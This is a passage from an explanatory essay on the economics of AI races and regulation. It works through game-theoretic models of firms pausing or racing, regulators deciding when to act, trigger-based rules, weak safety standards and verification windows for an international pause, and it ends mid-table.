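If B does not notice that A has stopped, B carries on, so the hazard remains and A loses ground until B finds out. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a random delay before a firm discovers that its rival has stopped. The table applies their formulas to the same firms, with r = 0.25 and a constant hazard of 1 a year. At this hazard, stopping is the best reply to a rival that has stopped. Values are in years of current profit.

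| What happens | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 4.00 |
| It stops first, and the rival notices after a month on average | 3.62 |
| It stops first, and the rival notices after a year on average | 1.96 |
| Both race until disaster | 0.95 |
| It stops first, and the rival notices after ten years on average | 0.85 |
| It stops first, and the rival never stops | 0.65 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the average delay is shorter than (λ − α + β)/(rα), which is 6.4 years here. If the delay is longer, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even though stopping together would be worth four times as much to each. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, as in an assurance game.

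If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a short delay, the two are in a war of attrition, because the one that stops second gains a small lead during the delay. With an average delay of one month, the payoff is 3.84 for stopping second and 3.62 for stopping first, a difference of 0.22. Each year that both keep racing lowers a firm's payoff by about 3, so holding out is worthwhile only if the rival will probably stop within about four weeks. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average time by which firms overshoot the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

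With these numbers, slow detection alone defeats restraint only if detection takes years. But detection is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because the model assumes that nobody can fake a stop or resume in secret.

### How much trust is enough

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and would follow if it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for rivals that never stop, whatever they see. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. A firm can now stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both firms can stop on a date that each expects.

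Fudenberg and Koh find three zones, depending on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are rational. When trust is intermediate, rational firms may both stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to keep racing, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. This limit falls as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, the probability is at most 25%.

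For the firms in the last table, the zones depend on the delay as follows.

| Average time to notice a stop | Low trust | Intermediate trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Below 16% | 16% to 38% | Above 38% |
| One year | Below 21% | 21% to 23% | Above 23% |
| Three months | Below 13% | None | Above 13% |

Faster detection can therefore hurt before it helps. If a stop took two years to notice, two firms that each put trust at 17% could stop together. If it took one year, they would race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it took three months, they would be in the high-trust zone, but the chance that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as 53%.

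If firms can detect sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But when a joint stop is expected, a firm also loses less by breaking it and continuing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If both firms do this, neither ever sees the proof. At intermediate levels of trust, this second effect can prevent the joint stop before detection is fast enough for either firm to stop first.

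With these numbers, faster detection can do this damage only when trust, the chance firms give that their rival is rational, is between about 14% and 22%. Outside that range, it either helps or makes no difference to the zone. The trust needed to leave the low-trust zone is this low because the hazard is high. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, with a one-year delay, firms need 46% trust to leave it. So trust matters most when the danger is moderate.

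### Slowing down and speeding up again

Real companies can start again after stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. Its two firms can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional readiness, advances at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

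Racing means developing at speed 1. Joint pacing means both firms advance at speed g, exactly at the threshold. Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, and let the hazard be the same at any point above the threshold. When both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β, or 0.2 a year. When both pace, it grows at half that rate. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 a year to growth, and joint pacing is better for both firms if the hazard exceeds that amount.

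In years of current profit, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67, and joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + hazard).

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 6.67 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | Both |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 6.67 | Both |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | 6.67 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is below 0.1, permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that races always gets at least the value it would get if both firms raced, because a slower rival can only leave it better off.

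Between 0.1 and 0.25, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium. When both slow down, each loses (1 − g)α = 0.25 a year of growth from its own progress but regains 0.15 because its rival advances more slowly. A firm that slows down alone loses the whole 0.25. If the two firms are level, it also gains no safety, because its rival carries the technology past the threshold anyway.

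A firm with a lead can gain some safety on its own by stopping at the threshold, because the frontier then stays there until its rival catches up. Stopping gives up 0.25 a year of growth, so it benefits the leader only if the hazard is higher than 0.25. Above that level, even a leader that expected its rival to race forever would stop for a while, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

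The pacing equilibrium also has a deadline, because firms that wait too long to slow down can lose their own reason to do so. Two firms that have already passed the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they run a risk while they wait. At a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms that have raced for two years would have to pause for another two, and pausing is then worth no more to them than racing on. If they race any longer, pausing is worth less. The deadline comes sooner when the hazard is lower. At a hazard of 0.12, it comes after only seven months of racing.

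Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the second from 0.25 to 0.1. Higher risk also favours pacing. Patience favours it too if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race.

When r plus the hazard is below α, as it is at a hazard of 0.2, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation between the firms is therefore not always safe for everyone else.

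The longer a firm can hide new capabilities before it deploys them, the harder pacing is to sustain, because its secret lead can grow to (1 − g) times this lag. In the example, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 11 months at a hazard of 0.12 and up to 5.9 years at a hazard of 0.2. They can sustain it with any lag if the hazard is above 0.25, but cannot sustain it however short the lag if the hazard is below 0.1. A lag of a few months therefore matters mainly when firms only barely prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag.

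### When waiting cannot change what the rival does

In both models, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines a race to deploy AGI in which the rival will deploy if the firm doesn't.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and is safe with probability 80%. A safe system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side, while a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 for each side. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying is better by 70, although it has a large expected loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, the values are −330 and −400, so deploying is still better by 70. The size of the loss doesn't change the difference because both sides bear it whoever deploys.

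Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which a side prefers deploying to following even though it expects deployment to bring a loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and deployment has a positive expected value only above it. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

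Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a side believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −300, and deploying first is better by 170. If the harm from a catastrophe doubles, the advantage of deploying first grows to 270.

Like the usual defence of racing, this shows only that deploying is the best reply to a rival that is about to deploy. If neither side deployed, each would get a payoff of 0.

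The cancellation also depends on timing. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time but compares leading and following at the same moment. If the rival took longer and deployed a system that was 90% likely to be safe, letting it go first would be worth −100, and waiting would be better. Tan's result is therefore strongest at the very end of a race, when neither side expects a delay to improve safety.

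Tan's main remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for it, with money posted in advance, and to share the prize. In the example, the race would cause premature deployment unless the loser were guaranteed about 49% of the prize. A government that expected a decisive military advantage would be unlikely to promise that much.

### Waiting to learn from the rival's release

A company may also wait so that its rival takes the risk of going first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately before deciding whether to release it later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period. If both products prove safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half the market.

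In this example, a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the whole market, and an unsafe one costs that firm 5 in liability. The two firms' products have the same faults, and the chance that they are unsafe is 20%. An early release has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the firms' combined earnings are highest when both wait. But a firm that releases alone also gets a later gain, equal to 0.8 times the amount by which its market share exceeds one half.

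| Market share of a firm that released first | Later gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | Releasing now is dominant |
| 70% | 0.16 | Each firm does best to copy the other |
| 60% | 0.08 | Waiting is dominant |

Releasing now is dominant if the gain exceeds 0.2, the whole expected loss, which a firm bears when it releases alone. Waiting is dominant if the gain is below 0.1, a firm's share of the loss when both release. In between, a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a "fear of missing out". Shared faults make early release more tempting because they raise the chance that both products are safe and the firms must divide the market later. With independent faults, the gain at an 80% share would be 0.19, and releasing now would no longer be dominant.

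The result changes if tests are imperfect. If private tests find only 80% of unsafe products in the case with a 60% share, a firm earns 0.32 by waiting while its rival releases, 0.28 by releasing while its rival waits, and 0.22 if both wait. Each firm would prefer the other to release first, because it would then learn whether its own product is safe. If the chance of an unsafe product is 22%, neither firm releases, even though each would earn 0.23 if both released and only 0.19 if both waited.

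Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they measure it against the firms' joint profit. When the harm to society is large, they find it is generally best for nobody to release in the first period, so the firms' reluctance to go first can protect the public. The motive to wait disappears if the first failure is a catastrophe that harms everyone, because no one is left to use the lesson. It is most plausible for faulty products that a company can withdraw.

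### Why transparency can help or hurt

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's one-shot model, teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can use this knowledge to match a rival's restraint.

In the timing models of Fudenberg and Koh, each firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still respond, so it can hold back if its rival does and race if its rival breaches that restraint. Transparency lowers the risk because it lets each firm base its conduct on the other's.

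Monitoring can also work against restraint. Tan expects it to calm a race early on, when it shows that no rival is close to deployment and there is time for more safety work. Near the end, a lagging side might learn from it that its rival is about to win, and deploy an unsafe system first. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from the model, but it follows the logic of preemption. An inspection system that reports only whether each side is keeping to an agreed limit would avoid some of this danger, but inspectors who can check the limit will often learn how advanced each side is.

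### What the models leave out

The main results all concern two players. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms if each sees immediately when another stops, and Tan argues that the loss from a catastrophe still cancels out with more players. Trust is harder to establish among more firms, because a single firm that never stops is enough to keep the hazard going. If a firm considers each of four rivals 80% likely to be rational, and their types are independent, it can be only 41% sure that all four are rational.

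Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard, although much of the real dispute is about how great the danger is. In the pacing example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.05 a year will race even if its rival correctly estimates it at 0.2 and offers to slow down. To change its mind, the firm would need better evidence about the risk, not better monitoring of its rival. The models also leave out the drawbacks of monitoring, including the secrets that a state reveals to inspectors.

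These models treat each player as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. But a government that wants to stop may not have the votes, and the next government may start again, so a state cannot promise the permanent stop that *Racing to Ruin* assumes. Investors may replace a chief executive who pauses, and rivals who expect this have less reason to pause too.

None of these models includes a regulator that chooses its own moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed speed that governments cannot raise by funding research, and firms slow down only if doing so is profitable. Tan and Choi and colleagues consider liability and other rules, but only as changes to the firms' payoffs. They do not ask when a government would adopt one, or what it would lose by waiting to learn more.

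## A regulator's reasons to wait, and the point at which they fail

A government may postpone a law because it expects to know more next year. That reason would hold even if no other country were developing AI. Most race models leave this reason out because their players already know how large the risk is.

### The case against early rules

Early rules rest on forecasts, and governments have often forecast technology badly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the United States tried to regulate home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. They think the country did better with the early internet, which it largely left alone. They also warn that regulatory systems are hard to change, so a government may be stuck with a mistaken rule. Mistaken rules can also do harm. Winter and Bullock think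 regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution.

The economist John Cochrane goes further and holds, according to chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what harm it causes. In a 2026 interview for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ryan Bourne asked Cochrane whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest companies. They were discussing the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement in which economists, including sixteen Nobel laureates, urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Someone who shares Cochrane's doubts about early rules could still want governments to prepare, because preparing is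 different from restricting AI.

The historical examples also favour waiting partly because the stakes were low. A government that was slow to regulate home taping could fix its mistake later with little harm done. Learning from experience did more harm with medicines. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States made rigorous clinical trials mandatory after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies.

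David Collingridge wrote in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Opponents of early rules tend to rely on the first half and supporters on the second. Eguiluz and colleagues point out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He favoured controls that people can adapt as evidence arrives.

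Which half matters more for AI depends on whether governments learn about the technology faster than they lose the ability to control it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to worry about losing control. If AI began to speed up its own development, several generations of progress could come in a short period, and regulators, courts and legislatures might not keep up. Winter and Bullock object to early rules but share this worry. A government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and draft flexible powers, so one that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the capacity to regulate.

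### What the option to wait is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the value of waiting before making an irreversible decision, such as whether to develop a natural area. Suppose that a dam is worth 60, and that the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A planner who compares averages builds the dam, because 60 is more than the valley's average value of 50. A planner who can wait until the valley's value is known builds only if it is 0, and gets 80 on average (half of 60 plus half of 100). Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 20 in income from the dam. Henry showed that planners who compare averages in this way choose the irreversible option too often.

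Both supporters and opponents of early AI regulation can use this argument. If the harm from AI is irreversible, a government should be quicker to restrict it, just as the planner should be slower to flood the valley. But a government should be slower to adopt a rule that is itself irreversible, because companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance or because legislatures rarely repeal laws. Robert Pindyck made this point about environmental policy in 2000. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favors acting early, but money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary can also be lost for good, which favors waiting. When to act therefore depends on how large and how likely each loss is, not just on whether it is irreversible.

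### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. AI will cause harm of 100 with probability 0.3. A rule costs 20 and prevents the harm completely. If the government waits one period, it learns for certain whether the harm is real, but if it is, the government suffers damage of 5 in the meantime. With probability c, it can then no longer regulate.

Acting now costs 20. Waiting costs nothing if the harm isn't real. If it is, the government loses 5, and then either pays 20 for the rule or suffers the harm of 100. The expected cost of waiting is

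0.3 × [5 + 20(1 − c) + 100c] = 7.5 + 24c.

Waiting therefore has a lower expected loss than the rule if c is below 0.52. With no risk of losing the chance to regulate, the expected loss from waiting is 7.5, much less than from the rule, because the rule would be unnecessary seven times out of ten. At c = 0.75, the expected loss from waiting is 25.5.

Now suppose there are two such governments. Each faces its own harm, which its own rule prevents. If only one regulates in the first period, business worth 10 moves from its country to the other. No business moves later, because by then both governments know the truth. The table shows the expected costs when c = 0.7, with A's cost first.

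| | B regulates now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates now | 20, 20 | 30, 14.3 |
| A waits | 14.3, 30 | 24.3, 24.3 |

Waiting leaves A 5.7 better off whatever B does, so it is dominant, but both governments would be better off still if they regulated together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, waiting is dominant whenever c is below 0.94. When c is below 0.52, waiting is also the best joint choice, so the governments need an agreement only when c is between 0.52 and 0.94. Above 0.94, each should regulate even if the other never does.

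This result depends on where the business goes. If it moves to third countries, a government that waits while its rival regulates gains none of it, and its cost at c = 0.7 is 24.3 instead of 14.3. Regulating is then the best reply to a rival that regulates, while waiting is still the best reply to one that waits, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

The thresholds also depend on how much a government learns by waiting, whether it can repeal the rule, and how severe the harm is. The first row below repeats the original example, and each later row changes one or two of its assumptions.

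| Change | Without a rival, waiting is cheaper if c is below | With a rival, waiting is dominant if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Waiting has only an even chance of revealing the truth | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The harm is 1,000, but its probability is 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The government can repeal an unnecessary rule | 0.08 | 0.50 |

If waiting reveals nothing, a government without a rival should never wait, because it will face the same choice later with less time. If the harm is 1,000, waiting is almost never justified, and the loss of business hardly matters by comparison. But if a harm of that size is only a tenth as likely, the case for waiting is stronger than in the original example, because an early rule would nearly always be unnecessary. Two governments can therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about waiting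 because they differ on its probability.

The last row assumes that the rule costs 5 to set up and 15 to keep, and that the government drops it if the harm turns out not to be real. Acting now then costs 9.5 on average, and waiting has little advantage. Supporters of early regulation can therefore answer much of the case for waiting by giving the rule an expiry date, provided the legislature lets it expire.

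### Slow adoption as a way to learn

The same reasoning can support a limit on the technology itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

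A sector should adopt the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)].

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and h and g are their growth rates. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. δ is the damage per unit of quality, and ρ is the discount rate.

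For example, suppose the new technology starts out 20% better than the old one, which grows at 2% a year. The discount rate is 5%, and a disaster does damage equal to twice the new technology's output. The probability of a disaster starts at 20%, the arrival rate is 10% a year, and there is a 50% chance that the sector cannot switch back. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, the sector should adopt it after about 12 years, when the probability of a disaster has fallen to 7%. If it grows at 4%, the sector should wait nearly 14 years, and at 4.5%, just over 17 years.

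When the possible damage is large, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, though defenders of racing usually conclude the opposite. The damage grows as the technology advances, and when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, a delay of a few years loses little by comparison.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector can correct this. If the government cannot set separate taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the danger has fallen far enough. Either policy has to be in place before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen, so the value of learning is a reason for the government to set a rule early and relax it later.

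But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. That is plausible for misuses that researchers can discover in tests, but less so for effects that appear only with wide use, such as the harm they fear chatbots could do to learning in secondary schools. If nobody used the technology, society would learn little about those effects from years without a disaster. Their model also has a single planner and no foreign rival, so the economy can't fall behind another by adopting slowly.

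*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers a regulator that is unsure how much harm an algorithm will do to people other than its developer. It finds that neither compulsory tests nor a requirement for official approval is enough for the best social outcome, but that compulsory tests combined with liability for the harm come close if tests are cheap. The tests also give the government information it might never get otherwise. A government that wants to learn before it regulates therefore has a reason to make testing compulsory first.

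### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

When a government postpones a rule to learn more about a technology, companies can keep developing it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which comes with time while the technology stays at the same scale, from learning by doing, which comes from developing it further or deploying it more widely. Learning by waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing is riskier because, in the paper's model, nobody can reverse an increase in scale. If a legislature waits for evidence while companies build larger systems, most of what it learns will come from learning by doing.

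Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a company that knows more about the technology than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a maximum scale, which it raises as it learns more. The company pays nothing to operate within the limit and must not exceed it.

Suppose society and the company each gain 10 from a further step in scale if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 30 but the company loses only 10. Society should want the step if the chance of harm is below 25%, while the company wants it if the chance is below 50%. If the company privately learns that the chance is 60%, it stops on its own, as society would want, so the regulator can leave it free to stop below the limit. If the company learns that the chance is 40%, it continues against society's interest, and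 only the limit can stop it.

A tax of 5 on the step would lower the company's cutoff to 25%, the right level. But to set that tax, the regulator would have to know how much of the harm the company bears. If the company loses only 1 when the technology is harmful, it would go ahead under the same tax at any chance of harm up to 45%. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better guaranteed result than the adaptive speed limit when the regulator knows neither what the company will learn nor how far its interests differ from society's.

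The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator will still want to carry out later. If a scheme with the same limit rewards a company for expanding towards it, the company may expand even after learning that it should stop, and the regulator would then do better to cancel the reward. A company that expects the reward to be cancelled may also stop or continue just to influence the regulator's next decision.

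The limit has to be a hard one. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a policy without a fixed maximum, such as a simple tax, can do arbitrarily badly. If the danger is a sudden disaster, each step that doesn't cause one makes a company slightly more confident, so it always has just enough reason to take another, even when a regulator with the same information would have stopped. The paper concludes that the limit should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a regulator with little expertise will either hold the technology back for too long or have no good basis for letting it advance.

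In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models seems premature in hindsight. More powerful models had not caused significant harm, and companies had learned much by building them. This is evidence for waiting, but it is limited. At the disaster rate from the adoption example, three years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to 16%, and the drop is smaller if the danger comes from abilities that the earlier models lacked.

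A speed limit can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result can account for this. But their model includes only one regulator. If a rival country keeps scaling, a government may want to raise its limit even when it has learned nothing new about the danger, and the proof that it will keep to its policy no longer applies. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

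### When a weak rule is worse than none

A government that thinks a strict rule is premature may pass a mild one as a precaution. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a mild rule can make products less safe. Its model, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and does some safety work on it. An application company then adapts the AI model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and does more safety work. The two share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount it does.

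Suppose that revenue equals the level of safety and that the companies split it equally. The table gives the results for several minimum standards.

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety work | Application company's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the application company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
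| 1.00 for the application company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the standard of 0.40, the developer knows that its partner must reach 0.40 regardless, so it spends nothing on safety. The finished product is less safe than it would have been without regulation. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A lower one changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer, though the developer then takes all of its partner's profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak standard for the application company makes the product less safe.

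Standards for both companies can double safety and leave both better off. The companies could not achieve this with a promise alone, because the application company moves last and would save money by doing less than it had agreed, but the law makes the promise credible. The case for a common rule between rival developers is similar, although here the companies are partners.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines "weak" narrowly, as a standard no higher than the companies would have reached without regulation. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which gives the companies a reason to invest without a rule. If customers can't see a danger, or if the danger is to other people, the companies may do so little that even a low standard is an improvement.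 The result therefore supports regulating developers as well as the companies that use their models, and gives little support to waiting.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) defends weak rules on political grounds, without replying to this model. He wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but thinks milder laws may reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime. He argues that supporting California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act does not crowd out a stronger bill, because neither competes with one. Both laws put duties on the developers of the most capable models, so they avoid the mistake that Laufer and colleagues describe. A weak law could still make legislators feel they have done enough. Dickens finds the evidence unclear on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones or reduce support for them.

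### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a strict rule now and have it take effect only if a stated event, the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be a model showing dangerous abilities in a test, or an accident above a certain size. This avoids burdening anyone with a rule that proves unnecessary, and the government doesn't have to find a majority for a new law in the middle of a crisis.

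In the worked example, suppose that writing the rule and watching for the trigger cost 3. If the harm is real, the rule takes effect after one period, except that with probability f the trigger fails. The expected cost is

3 + 0.3 × [5 + 20(1 − f) + 100f] = 10.5 + 24f.

The trigger's cost is the cost of waiting with f in place of c, plus 3. The trigger is therefore better than waiting if f is more than 0.125 below c, and better than acting now if f is below 0.40. With c = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the trigger costs 15.3, compared with 20 for acting now and 24.3 for waiting.

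A trigger also helps with competition, because a rule doesn't drive business abroad while it binds nobody. At c = 0.7, a government whose rival waits has a loss of 30 if it regulates now, 24.3 if it waits and 15.3 if it adopts the trigger. If the rival regulates now, the loss is again 9 lower with the trigger than with waiting. So waiting can be worse than a trigger even when it is better than an immediate rule whatever the rival does. A government that says it cannot act alone still has to explain why it hasn't adopted a trigger.

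The advantage disappears if the trigger is likely to fail, which can happen if it measures the wrong thing. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act distinguishes between developers partly by the number of calculations used in training, while SB 1047, a California bill that did not become law, used the amount invested. Regulators can check such figures, but how well they indicate danger changes over time. Barnett's estimates imply that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model could soon stay far below a trigger set for today's models. A test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly but is harder to define and run. If the developer runs the test, it also controls the evidence that would require it to stop.

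An over-sensitive trigger also raises the expected cost. In the example, it rises by 1.4 for every ten percentage points added to the chance of a false alarm. A trigger is of little use to a government that has no inspectors to notice when it is met and no staff to enforce the rule, so Winter and Bullock's argument for building capacity applies here too. With f = 0.2, a government could spend up to 7.7 on the rule and the capacity it requires before acting now had the lower expected cost.

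Governments can also revise the trigger just before the rule takes effect, as developers can with the thresholds they set for themselves. By then, companies know what the rule will cost them and have a strong reason to lobby against it. The evidence may also be less clear than the example assumes. Suppose the trigger occurs but the harm still has only a 25% chance of being real, so the expected harm is 25. A government without a rival should let the rule take effect, because the rule costs 20, which is less than the expected harm. But if acting alone still adds 10 to the cost, the total is 30, and the government does better to raise the threshold. To prevent this, rival governments would have to agree on the trigger in advance, so that the rule takes effect in both countries at once.

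## How fast the time to act runs out: calibrated models and measurements

Even a rule that takes effect in two rival countries at once can fail if one secretly breaks it and the other finds out too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time each country would have to respond if the other cheated, and finds that this time shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey it. The paper uses the plan in *AI 2040* as its test case. In that scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by pausing for five years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

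Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

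### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion can be quick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though little about the system was public. But diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy.

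Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and stops. The follower is six months behind, so it closes about 17 units a month at first, 13 through diffusion and 3 or 4 through its own research. After six months the gap is still 31 units, and the follower needs another six months to close it. With a six-month lead, the leader therefore has a year before the follower catches up.

If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

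catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

Gan uses this relationship in reverse. He assumes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, and infers that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a lead of four months and 58% with a lead of eight. In his full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the share is 81% instead of about 80%. Nobody has measured this share directly.

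A leader can slow down and keep its lead if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the full model, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its computing power on capability research to do this, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that pace the follower almost catches up, and the leader has no time to react to a surprise.

### How a pause uses up the response window

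The response window is the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. For the leader in Gan's example, it is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

During a pause that both countries obey, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power. In the example with 100 units, its own research would be four times as fast after two years, and it would catch up in about five months. In Gan's full model, catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after one year and 5.74 months if it cheats after two.

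Whether the pause holds depends on what a country gains by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6, so without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival notices within the window, it resumes racing and both get 1.0. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the rival has a 32% chance of noticing.

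With a shorter window, inspectors have to find a breach sooner, so keeping the same chance of catching one costs more. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window in months. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months for both to pause.

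| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
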